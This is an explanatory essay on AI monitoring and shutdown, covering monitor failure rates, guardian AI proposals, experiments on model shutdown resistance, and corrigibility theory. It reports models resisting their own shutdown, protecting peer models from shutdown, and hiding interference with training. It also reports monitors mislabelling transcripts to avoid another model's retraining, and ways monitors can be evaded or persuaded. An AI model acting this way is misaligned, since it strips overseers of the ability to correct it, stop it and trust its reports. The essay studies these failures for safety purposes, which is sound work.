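Published figures suggest that real monitors may raise fewer alarms than the one in this example. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor examined tens of millions of coding sessions over five months. It sent human reviewers about 1,000 moderate alerts, many set off by staff testing the monitor, and none at the highest severity. With 20 million sessions, that would be one alert in 20,000. But the figures don't show how many problems the monitor missed, so the low alert rate alone isn't evidence that it works well.

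### When two monitors miss the same thing

An obvious way to catch more dangerous sessions is to add a second monitor. If each monitor misses 10 per cent of dangerous sessions, and their misses are independent, only 1 per cent will get past both, a tenfold reduction for twice the monitoring.

The improvement shrinks quickly if some of the misses have a common cause. Suppose that a fifth of each monitor's misses come from a weakness they share. In 2 per cent of dangerous sessions, both monitors then fail together. Each also misses another 8 per cent for its own reasons, and those misses coincide in 8 per cent of 8 per cent of sessions, or 0.64 per cent. Together, the two monitors miss

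2% + (8% × 8%) ≈ 2.6%.

This is more than two and a half times the figure for independent monitors. A third monitor with the same weakness would lower this figure only to about 2.05 per cent, and even a hundred would not bring it below 2 per cent. Engineers who assess nuclear plants use much the same calculation for backup pumps and generators.

AI monitors may share many weaknesses. Like a model and its fallback, they may have the same training data or servers. Even monitors from different companies may read the same written reasoning, which might not mention what the agent is doing. Agents could also persuade a monitor, since it has to read what they write. OpenAI found that agents in the July incident took on goals from one another's messages. Researchers have also reported peer-preservation, in which one model acts to keep another from being shut down, so two monitors could share a reason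 to stay silent.

A second monitor is therefore most useful when it monitors different data from the first and was built by different people. A program that counts a sandbox's outside connections may be far less intelligent than a model that reads chains of thought, but it won't fail for the same reasons.

### Who watches the monitor?

Adding an AI to watch the monitor doesn't solve the problem, because something then has to watch that AI. The final check has to be one that people can make themselves.

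People can test a monitor by planting dangerous sessions among the real ones and counting how many it catches. To be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of dangerous sessions, testers would have to plant about 300 and see it catch every one. Even then, the result would apply only to dangers similar to the planted ones. A capable monitor might also recognise the tests and behave differently in real use.

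Outsiders can find weaknesses that a developer overlooks. Axios reports that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several weaknesses the company had not known about, some of which it has since fixed. OpenAI plans to have its own models test its research systems continuously. Using models is cheaper than three weeks of expert work, but they may miss the same weaknesses when testing that they would miss when monitoring.

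A fail-safe design can stop everything that depends on a monitor if the monitor crashes and its signal disappears, but it doesn't help if the monitor keeps running and wrongly reports that all is well. In the September incident, the monitor raised the alarm correctly, but the automatic stop failed. Testers therefore need to plant a test case and follow it from the alert until the agent has stopped.

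They should also confirm the stop without relying on the monitor. OpenAI warns customers that an alert marked as paused shows only that the system registered a block, not that the agent has stopped, and advises them to check their own records.

### Power to stop, restart or veto

An AI that can only stop other systems is much safer than one that can also restart them or overrule a person who wants to stop them. People usually notice a wrong stop because it halts somebody's work, and they can correct it by restarting the system. But an AI that can restart systems can undo a person's correct decision to stop one, and people may not notice until the system has done damage.

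Agents in the July incident used a crude form of this power on each other. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission and carried on. Other agents declined to take part, and some interfered with the transfer of private data, but none of them had the authority to end the attack.

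A veto is dangerous for a different reason. Suppose that a person and an AI monitor each miss 10 per cent of dangerous systems and would wrongly stop 1 per cent of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Who can order a stop | Dangerous systems left running | Harmless systems stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person alone | 10% | 1% |
| Either the person or the AI | 1% | About 2% |
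| Only both together | 19% | 0.01% |

Requiring the AI's agreement nearly eliminates wrong stops, so a company might like the idea. But it also leaves almost twice as many dangerous systems running as when the person decides alone. If the AI were hostile or broken, the difference would be far greater. With an AI that never agreed to a stop, the person would still stop 90 per cent of dangerous systems if either could act alone, but none if both had to agree.

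A layered monitor can have a hidden veto of this kind. OpenAI's investigators examine what the detectors pass on to them. Layers like these save computing power and reduce false alarms, but a session that the detectors overlook may never reach an investigator. If each layer missed a tenth of what it should catch, the two would miss 19 per cent between them.

An AI with the power to stop other systems could also do harm. It could halt a hospital's scheduling or a power company's forecasts at a bad moment, and stopping an AI that runs a cooling plant could damage equipment unless simpler controls take over. The AI could stop other monitors too, including any that watch it. People who give an AI this power need to limit which systems it covers and keep the power to restart them for themselves. OpenAI has said that it will set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting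 it. Few people should be able to approve a restart, and there is little reason to let an AI do it.

### Guardian AIs

Some researchers have proposed giving AI a much broader role as a guardian. The most ambitious proposal is in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012), by the American AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself so quickly that people can no longer predict or control what follows. Goertzel's "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than people and connected to surveillance systems and robots worldwide. It would prevent anyone from building technology that threatened its mission, including more advanced AI.

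Goertzel anticipated that such a system could be dangerous and proposed several limits. The Nanny would have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that most people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

The Nanny is meant to give people time to learn how to build a safe superhuman AI, but they would already need to know how in order to build the Nanny. If the limits on it failed, nobody could easily switch it off, because it would control the surveillance and the robots. Governments would also have to agree on who should build it. Still, the proposal accounts for the possibility that only an AI could stop another AI everywhere in the world at once.

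In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, a computer scientist, made a more modest proposal. Their "AI Guardians" would be separate programs that check whether AI systems in use keep to the law and to human values. They argued that people could not do this unaided, because AI systems change as they learn and are too complex to inspect by hand. For example, a self-driving car might learn from other drivers to ignore the speed limit, and a guardian would detect the change.

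This is close to what AI companies now do with monitors. Each guardian would oversee a limited set of systems, so its failure would do far less harm than a Nanny's. But a guardian that learns can change in ways its owners don't expect, and one that doesn't may fall behind the systems it checks. Laws and values are also harder to turn into a test than a speed limit. A guardian might have to decide whether a sales agent has misled a customer, a question judges disagree on.

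Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, has tried to deal with the guardian's own motives. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals in the world and take no actions there. It would develop theories to explain what it observed and use them to answer questions with probabilities. As a safeguard, it would estimate how likely an agent's next action was to cause harm, and other software would block the action if the probability exceeded a limit that people had set.

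If this worked, the guardian would have no reason to protect itself or another AI, which would remove one of the most worrying causes of shared failure. Any mistakes it made would be unintentional. But it would still have to be capable enough to understand the agent it was checking, and developers don't yet know how to guarantee that a very capable system trained on human writing has no goals. Connecting the Scientist AI's answers to a switch would also create a combined system that acts, so the limits on that switch matter as much as the design of the Scientist AI itself.

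People would also have to choose the limit carefully. Suppose they block any action with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm. An agent that takes 10,000 actions, each just under that limit and independent of the others, has about a 63 per cent chance of causing serious harm at least once. A stricter limit would block more harmless work. The Scientist AI would also need to judge long sequences of actions together, because an agent can do harm through many steps that each look safe.

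## Do current models carry out shutdowns when told to?

Most models that researchers have tested shut themselves down when the instructions clearly put shutdown ahead of everything else. They are less reliable when a shutdown conflicts with their task, or when the system to be shut down is another AI. In published experiments, the share of shutdowns that models failed to carry out ranges from zero to 99 per cent.

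### When the job leads to another model's shutdown

The main study of this situation is *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. It covers eight models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7. An earlier version, which Fortune (2026) reported on in April, covered seven.

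Each model acted as an agent at a fictional company and received one of six office tasks. In some tasks it had to assess a peer agent under a policy of shutting down any agent that scored too low. The researchers chose the data so that an accurate assessment would always lead to a shutdown. In other tasks the model had to move or clear files before a server closed, and following the instructions meant losing the peer's weights.

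The model also received a record of its past dealings with the peer. In the main version, this was a memory file that summarised 47 rounds of trust games, in which players gain by cooperating but can also cheat. A friendly peer had a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a neutral one 5.2 and a hostile one 2.1. Nobody asked the model to protect the peer. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune that peer-preservation "was not mentioned in the prompt at all".

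All eight models tested did not carry out some of the shutdowns required of them. This happened most often with friendly peers, at rates of up to 99 per cent, but also with peers the models recognised as uncooperative. Models also resisted their own shutdown more when a peer was present.

The 99 per cent figure is the highest rate among 144 combinations of eight models, six tasks and three histories, so it is a poor guide to the typical rate. A more informative finding is that every model did this at least sometimes, and more often for a friendly peer.

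For the assessment tasks, the researchers subtracted ordinary leniency. If a model gave a failing peer a passing score in 60 of 100 trials when a shutdown depended on the score, and in 15 of 100 when nothing depended on it, they would record a rate of 45 per cent. Without this correction, a model that was only a generous or careless marker would appear to be protecting its peer.

Some models openly refused the task, particularly the two Claude models, which sometimes called the peer's shutdown unethical. A refusal also leaves the peer running, but the person in charge knows about it and can give the job to someone else. If the model only appears to have shut the peer down, nobody has a reason to check.

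Other researchers later repeated the experiment with five of the eight models, running each combination of model, task and history 50 times. For most tasks, they again found that models protected friendlier peers more. Their rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates, but some rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up. Google may have altered the model in the meantime. If so, measured rates can go out of date without any announcement.

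*Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the original team, moved the file tasks into Gemini CLI and OpenCode, which people use to run agents on real work. The team ran Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI and GLM 5 in OpenCode, with a friendly peer and 100 trials of each task. The behaviour also appeared in these programs, so it isn't peculiar to the team's own test software.

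### When a model faces its own shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies catastrophic risks from AI, asked models to solve a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that asking for the next problem would shut down its computer. In the first round, OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, while Grok 3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 never did.

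Palisade then extended the experiment to thirteen models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosopher's critique of the evidence, gives the rates. With no instruction to allow the shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted it in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the user's message told them to allow it, the rate dropped to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to accept the shutdown even with its task unfinished lowered its rate to 67 per cent, and adding that this took priority over any other instruction lowered it to 2 per cent.

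In Palisade's first set of tests, models also resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the app developer's standing instructions than when it came from the user. OpenAI trains its models to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and Palisade could not explain the result. This is a problem for any company that plans to rely on a standing instruction to make its agents accept shutdown.

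Palisade Research's *Technical Report*, published in February 2026, describes a similar test with a robot dog. A language model used the robot's camera to steer it on patrol around a room, and sometimes saw a person press a large red shutdown button. The model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate in simulation, but not to zero. Ten trials are too few to show that the real robot was safer than the simulated one, since 3 out of 10 is consistent with a true rate between about 11 and 60 per cent.

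### What could explain the failures

Researchers have proposed at least five explanations, which lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | A test that bears on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unclear instructions | Resistance ends once the model knows which instruction comes first | State the priority, or order the shutdown after the task is finished |
| Role-play | Resistance depends on how much the scene resembles a story or puzzle | Use real company names and everyday software |
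| Habits learned from human text | Models favour friends over strangers, as people do | Change the history between the model and its peer |
| Over-generalised harm avoidance | Models protect people as much as other AIs, and often refuse openly | Replace the peer with a human employee |
| A real aim | Resistance persists across settings and despite clear orders | Vary the setting, the peer and the monitoring |

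The evidence that unclear instructions explain failures to shut down is strongest in Palisade's maths test. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, built their own version in 2025 and ran it 1,000 times with each set of instructions. They counted anything other than immediate shutdown as a failure, including harmless steps such as handing in the answers early. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7 per cent of runs when given no instruction about shutdown and in 84 per cent when told to allow it. When it was also told that shutdown took priority and how to comply, it complied every time.

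It still complied when told that a newer model would replace it. The same instructions ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. All three models also complied every time when the order to shut down came after they had finished the maths. A model that valued survival for its own sake should have resisted then too.

Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports Palisade's reply that stricter wording "often does not eliminate" the resistance and that models will often face conflicting instructions in real use. Despite this disagreement, both teams think the maths results come largely from a drive to finish the task, which training rewards, rather than from a general wish to survive.

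It is unclear how worrying such a drive is. On one view, it is what instrumental convergence predicts, and the model avoids shutdown for the same reason as Russell's coffee robot. Adding a sentence to the instructions to correct this one behaviour does nothing about other unwanted actions that might also help to finish a task.

The opposing view is that a goal a person has just typed is much less dangerous than one the model carries from job to job. If people can reliably add "allow us to turn you off, whatever else we have asked", they have a workable safeguard. The disagreement is therefore about whether such instructions will keep working as models take on longer and more complicated jobs. Some researchers are also trying to design models that have no motive to avoid being shut down.

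Unclear instructions explain the peer study's results less well. The other team that repeated the study had an AI classify Kimi K2.5's written reasoning in trials where the model protected its peer. The AI classified 99 per cent of these trials as cases where the model noted the conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead. In a follow-up, the original team added explicit instructions, for example that nobody needed the files on the server any more, including the weights. The team still described the models as acting "in defiance of user instructions".

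The tasks gave models unusual freedom, though, because the standard instructions told them that they could not ask for clarification and did not need permission to finish the task. A sensible employee would ask before destroying something valuable, so the researchers also ran a version without those lines. They ran another that replaced the peer's weights with a customer database of about 850 gigabytes, to see whether models were merely reluctant to delete large and valuable files.

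Some evidence supports role-play as an explanation for models resisting shutdown. In 89 per cent of the runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was told to allow shutdown but did not comply at once, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. When Palisade told models that they would never run again after the shutdown, all the models it tested resisted more. That could reflect a survival motive, but it could also be role-play, since similar lines appear in stories about rogue AI.

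A model that resists shutdown only because it is playing a role can still keep a server running. Knowing why it resists mainly helps the people trying to stop it find a remedy. If dramatic wording sets off the behaviour, plainly worded shutdown orders should work better.

It is hard to tell whether models protect other AIs because of habits learned from human text or because of over-generalised harm avoidance. Fortune reports that the Berkeley team considered both explanations, along with "something resembling AI solidarity". If solidarity were the cause, models should protect an AI more than a person. The repeat study tested this with four models by replacing the peer AI with an employee who would lose their job after a low score. The models protected the employee about as much as the AI, with no significant difference.

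This weakens the case for loyalty among AIs, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. With 50 trials in each group and rates near one half, a gap of almost 20 percentage points on a single task could be due to chance. The effect of a friendly history is consistent with human habits, since people also go easier on colleagues they like. The Claude models' open refusals are better explained by harm avoidance.

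The best evidence for a real aim comes from tests of whether models behave differently when nobody is watching. Potter and colleagues found that some models carried out fewer shutdowns when told that the process ran without human review. Unclear instructions cannot easily explain this, because the shutdown policy was the same in both cases. But the monitored models were also told that evaluators who broke the policy would face retraining or replacement, so the difference might be a response to that threat rather than to the monitoring.

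Results from 2025 also complicate the simpler explanations. Anthropic placed models in a fictional company where an executive planned to replace them. Most acted against the executive even when they had no assigned goal and the replacement had the same priorities as they did. Their written reasoning included claims that self-preservation was critical, arguments that the company would be worse off without them, and suspicions about the set-up. Anthropic thought there were probably several causes. Fortune reports that Google DeepMind research from March 2026 linked such findings to prompts that stressed the model's goal.

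No single explanation covers all the results. The models' focus on completing the task explains most of the results in the maths tests, while a mixture of learned habits and harm avoidance is more plausible for the peer study. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* arranges the findings in three stages: models protecting their own preferences, threatening people, and protecting other models. These stages are useful for sorting experiments, but they don't show that models move from one to the next, since the behaviours may have different causes. Turner's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* quotes Palisade as calling the lack of robust explanations "not ideal".

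In the Qwen3.5 family, which runs from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), larger models generally protected peers less, though not at every step up in size. Giving a model more time to reason increased peer-preservation in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. Any prediction that the behaviour will grow or fade with capability has to account for both patterns.

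### Results from newer models

The most detailed work on newer models tests whether they faithfully carry out decisions about AI systems other than shutdowns. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran each of twelve models 20 times as an agent in a fictional AI company that was about to train away part of another model's ability to report on itself. The agent had already objected, and the project's leader had overruled it.

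Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of its 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised change once. The other ten models hid nothing in a combined 200 runs, but most of them sometimes blocked or altered the work without permission and told the team afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 runs, GPT-5.5 in 7 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2. Twenty runs per model can show that a behaviour recurs, but they are too few to rank the models.

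A second experiment is directly relevant to AI monitors. Lynch and colleagues showed a model a transcript in which another AI had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether that AI had complied. The right answer was always no. Some prompts added that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would be used to train the behaviour out of future models. When the prompt included that statement, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 85.6 per cent of 90 calls and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74.4 per cent.

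When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the wrong label would train away the refusals, the error rates fell to 16.7 and 3.3 per cent. The transcripts had not changed, so the models were choosing labels partly for their effects. Models from other companies gave wrong answers in 1.1 to 14.4 per cent of calls. The comparison favours those models, because the researchers had picked transcripts about issues on which Claude models tend to have strong views. The 90 calls also covered only 18 different transcripts.

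Stricter wording reduced errors here too. With a precise definition of compliance, Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 6.7 per cent, and it gave no usable label in about three-quarters of calls, mostly because it declined to give one. Adding an option to decline while keeping the original definition also reduced errors, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7 per cent of calls.

Operators who rely on an AI monitor should therefore be careful about what it knows. Knowing that an alarm will lead to another model's retraining or shutdown may affect whether the monitor raises it. Operators could leave these consequences out of the monitor's instructions, although a capable model may guess them.

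Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that this more recent model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it did try to game its grading. The contrast with Gemini 3.1 Pro is encouraging, but the two models faced different tests. Google's tests also concern noticing, the first step of the shutdown chain, and a model that leaves monitoring alone might still fail to carry out a shutdown.

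Training can also reduce a known problem. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the 2025 scenarios in which models acted against the executive. They then found other failures by testing new situations, so good results on an old test are weak evidence of how models will behave in untested ones.

### From test scenarios to deployed systems

A test scenario can show that a model is capable of not carrying out a shutdown, and which changes make this more or less likely, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. Lynch and colleagues deliberately looked for failures and adjusted their scenarios until they found some, so their rates apply only to those scenarios.

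Thorstad gives more reasons to be cautious about Palisade's results. The models were doing maths, and nothing terrible would have happened if they had continued. Palisade had studied only one task, and just one of its thirteen models kept resisting at a high rate after being told to stop. He accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but thinks this falls far short of showing that future models will resist when their actions would cause a catastrophe.

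His argument is a better reason to doubt confident predictions of disaster than to feel reassured. Nobody can run a test in which a real catastrophe depends on the outcome, so evidence about such cases will always be indirect. Models might be more willing to stop if they understood that people would otherwise die, but they might also have stronger reasons to continue if they had a larger goal at stake.

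Models can also recognise a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the possibility in its written reasoning in 12 of its 20 runs in the training scenario. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, which is too small a difference to mean much. In the follow-up to the peer study, agents discovered in 16 trials that the file standing in for the peer's weights was almost entirely zeros. The researchers saw no major change in behaviour, but a model may suspect a test without writing it down. A model that suspects a test might behave better because it thinks people are watching, or worse because it thinks nothing is real.

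The DeepMind team's test had no failures in 1,000 runs, but that result is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. If a company stopped 100,000 agents a day by asking them to shut themselves down, that rate would leave 300 running each day. The 0.3 per cent limit would apply only if the company's real orders closely resembled the tested ones, because small differences in wording changed the results so much.

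These rates apply only to shutdowns that a model has to carry out or can interfere with, not to a switch outside its reach. A company that relies on a model's cooperation could measure the failure rate in real use by stopping a random sample of working agents each week and checking independently whether they had stopped. This would test ordinary conditions, with real tasks and real histories between agents, but it would provide little evidence about a rare emergency.

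## Can an AI be designed so that it has no reason to resist shutdown?

Nobody has yet designed a capable AI that is certain to have no reason to resist shutdown. Researchers have several partial designs that remove the reason under precisely stated assumptions. Nearly all of this work concerns one AI and its own off-switch, and much of it does not apply to an AI that runs other systems.

### A robot that is unsure what people want

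Russell's coffee robot disables its off-switch because it is certain of its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) analyzes what happens when a robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is.

In the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The robot can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by proposing the action and waiting for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

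If the robot acts at once, it can expect the average value of U, written E[U]. If it defers to a person who knows U and chooses rationally, the person allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. The robot can then expect the average of whichever is larger, U or 0. That larger number is never below U and never below 0, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Deferring is therefore never worse than the other two choices, and it is better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

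Suppose a robot estimates that its action has a 90 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 10 per cent chance of doing 20 units of harm.

| Robot's choice | Action is good (90%) | Action is harmful (10%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the person | +10 | 0 | 9 |

Deferring to the person is worth an average of 2 units more than acting, because the person prevents a harm of 20 units that had a 1 in 10 chance of happening. The robot leaves its switch alone because the person's decision gives it information it doesn't have. If the switch worked at random, the robot would learn nothing from it and would have no reason to wait.

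People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability x, whether the action is good or harmful, deferring is worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − x) − 0.1 × 20 × x = 9 − 11x.

Deferring to the person is better than acting at once only when x, the person's error rate, is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent. Above that rate, the robot does more good on average by ignoring them.

The robot tolerates fewer mistakes as it becomes more confident. If it were 99 per cent sure that the action was good, it would defer only to a person who erred less than about 2 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in the limiting case, a robot certain of the action's utility, U, defers only to a person who never errs. For example, they say a self-driving car should not offer an off-switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool.

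Designers can't solve this by making the robot extremely unsure of what people want, because such a robot does little useful work. In simulations, this loss of usefulness grew faster when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modelled a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any beliefs the robot has and any pattern of mistakes the person makes. It shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, which the robot still has to estimate correctly.

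### If the robot's uncertainty is about the wrong thing

Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that the result depends on programmers correctly describing what the robot might be wrong about. If they leave out the possibility that the action is harmful, the robot is certain that U is +10 and treats any attempt to stop it as a mistake. Carey suggested looking for designs that depend on getting fewer things right, for example by relying on one small module that engineers can verify instead of a complete description of human values.

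*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) had already raised a similar problem. In its example, an AI tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. Its programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are unhappy. But the AI is open to learning only what produces satisfaction, not whether satisfaction is the right goal, so it might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

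Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another limit, which is that the robot in their game can learn about U only from the person's decision. If it could learn about U another way, it might disable the switch, investigate, and decide for itself. In the example above, perfect information from another source would be worth 9, while deferring to a fallible person is worth 9 − 11x. The philosopher Sven Neth added in 2025 that an AI might not value learning at all, or might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences from their actions.

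Thorstad is more optimistic because a shutdown request is evidence. If people urgently ask an AI to stop, it should take the possibility of catastrophe more seriously. His argument holds if the AI was reasonably unsure to begin with. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its action is harmful, and a person who errs 10 per cent of the time orders it to stop. Its estimate of harm should rise to 50 per cent. Continuing would then be worth −5, so the robot should stop. But a robot that started out 99 per cent sure the action was harmless would raise its estimate of harm only to about 8 per cent. It would still value continuing at 7.5 and would override the order.

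### When the overseer is another AI

The argument for deferring requires the overseer's decisions to reveal what is good for people, but the overseer doesn't have to be human. If an AI judged what is good for people more accurately than a person does, the robot would have a stronger reason to defer to it. In the example, oversight by a person who errs 10 per cent of the time is worth 7.9, while oversight by an AI that errs 5 per cent of the time is worth 8.45.

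The robot now has a reason to prefer the AI's judgement to the person's. If the person tells it to stop and the AI tells it to continue, a robot that trusts the more accurate judge may continue. People who want to make the final decision would have to give the robot some other reason to obey them.

Deferring to an AI overseer can also be worth no more than acting at once. A copy of the robot with the same information would approve the action every time, because it would make the same estimate of the average value, 7. An overseer that always protects its peers, as models sometimes did in the shutdown experiments, would add no value either.

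In many systems, an AI would pass on a person's decision instead of making its own. If the person is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the AI passes on the opposite order 10 per cent of the time, the robot receives the wrong order 18 per cent of the time. Deferring is then worth 7.02, barely more than acting alone. Adding a second AI with the same error rate would lower this to about 6.3, and the robot would do better to ignore the order. Intermediaries can therefore give a well-meaning robot a reason to disobey, even if none of them is hostile.

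### Learning algorithms that ignore interruptions

A robot can also learn to resist shutdown by trial and error, without reasoning about its off-switch. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, someone has to shut it down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. Ignoring the time it takes to get outdoors, the average reward for going out is therefore about 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting indoors. The robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owner wanted it to bring in the outside boxes first.

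In this example, the robot avoids the place where people interrupt it. A robot that could disable its switch might learn to do that instead. Orseau and Armstrong wanted the robot to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, but still stop when somebody did. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, not as a feature of the world. Whether the robot then learns to avoid interruptions depends on its learning algorithm.

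Q-learning, a standard method, updates the robot's estimate of an action's value using

reward now + discount × value of the best next action.

Sarsa, another standard method, uses

reward now + discount × value of the next action actually taken.

Suppose that the robot's best action outside is to carry a box, worth 1, but on half of its trips an interruption forces it to stop, worth 0. Q-learning credits every trip with 1, because carrying the box was still the best action, so the robot keeps going outside. Sarsa credits uninterrupted trips with 1 and interrupted trips with 0, so its estimate settles near 0.5 and the robot stays inside. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense and show how a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

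The proof requires the robot to explore situations enough to learn what to do in them, which may not happen if people always interrupt it there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let some interruptions fail, at a rate that falls towards zero. In one version of their formula, with a constant of 1, the robot would ignore 10 per cent of interruptions in a situation it had met 100 times, and 1 per cent after 10,000 times. A smaller constant reduces these failures, but an emergency switch that sometimes fails by design would be hard to accept outside a laboratory.

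Installing a kill switch is easy, but it is hard to make sure that an agent doesn't learn to avoid it. For this reason, *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) rejects the newspapers' description of research on safe interruptibility as Google's "big red button".

Orseau and Armstrong also prove that even an idealised learner, too demanding for any real computer to run, can be safely interruptible in predictable environments. This shows that intelligence alone doesn't make an AI resist shutdown, but it doesn't show that today's models are safe. Developers often train language models with methods that, like Sarsa, learn from the actions the model actually takes. A model may also learn about off-switches from its training text before anyone interrupts it.

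### What corrigibility requires

An AI that merely stops when told is not necessarily safe, since it may have made sure beforehand that nobody would tell it. Soares and colleagues therefore asked for a broader property, corrigibility, which means that an AI does not resist people who correct it, change it or shut it down. They set at least four conditions:

1. The AI tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
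2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least reports the fault.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

The last condition is that a corrigible AI may create other agents only if they are also corrigible. Otherwise, an AI could obey every shutdown order while the agents it had created continued its work.

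An AI could be given one goal for normal operation and another, shutting down, that takes over when somebody presses a button. Soares and colleagues show that this design fails because the AI can gain by influencing whether the button is pressed. Suppose the AI expects normal operation to be worth 10. If shutting down is worth 4, the AI gains by preventing anyone from pressing the button. If shutting down is worth 15, it gains by getting somebody to press the button, perhaps by behaving badly. It has no incentive either way only if shutting down is also worth 10, and the value required changes whenever the AI's prospects change.

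Penalising the AI for interfering with the shutdown button leaves its incentive to interfere in place, so it has a reason to look for kinds of interference that the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this approach to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread.

### Paying an AI not to care

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a way to keep the two values equal. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. This would not protect anyone from a very capable AI, which could take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong suggested making the AI indifferent to whether the explosion took place.

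Soares and colleagues turned this idea into a formula. When somebody presses the button, the AI receives the value of shutting down plus a compensation equal to

expected value of normal operation if nobody presses − expected value of shutting down if somebody does.

The AI then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that it shuts down when told to and will not give up anything, however small, to make a press more or less likely.

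However, the same compensation removes any reason for the AI to make sure other machines can stop. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a construction site and writes the software for its heavy machinery. It could make the software halt the machines safely when somebody presses the button. Suppose adding this feature takes slightly more work, which lowers the project's value from 100 to 99, but a shutdown without the feature would be a disaster worth −1,000.

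| | Value of normal operation | Value of shutting down | Compensation | Total if somebody presses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machines obey the button | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Machines ignore the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The compensation cancels out the disaster, so the AI chooses the machines that ignore the button. It would make the same choice even if the disaster were a million times worse. Soares and colleagues think this flaw will be hard to fix, because it comes from the balancing that makes the AI indifferent.

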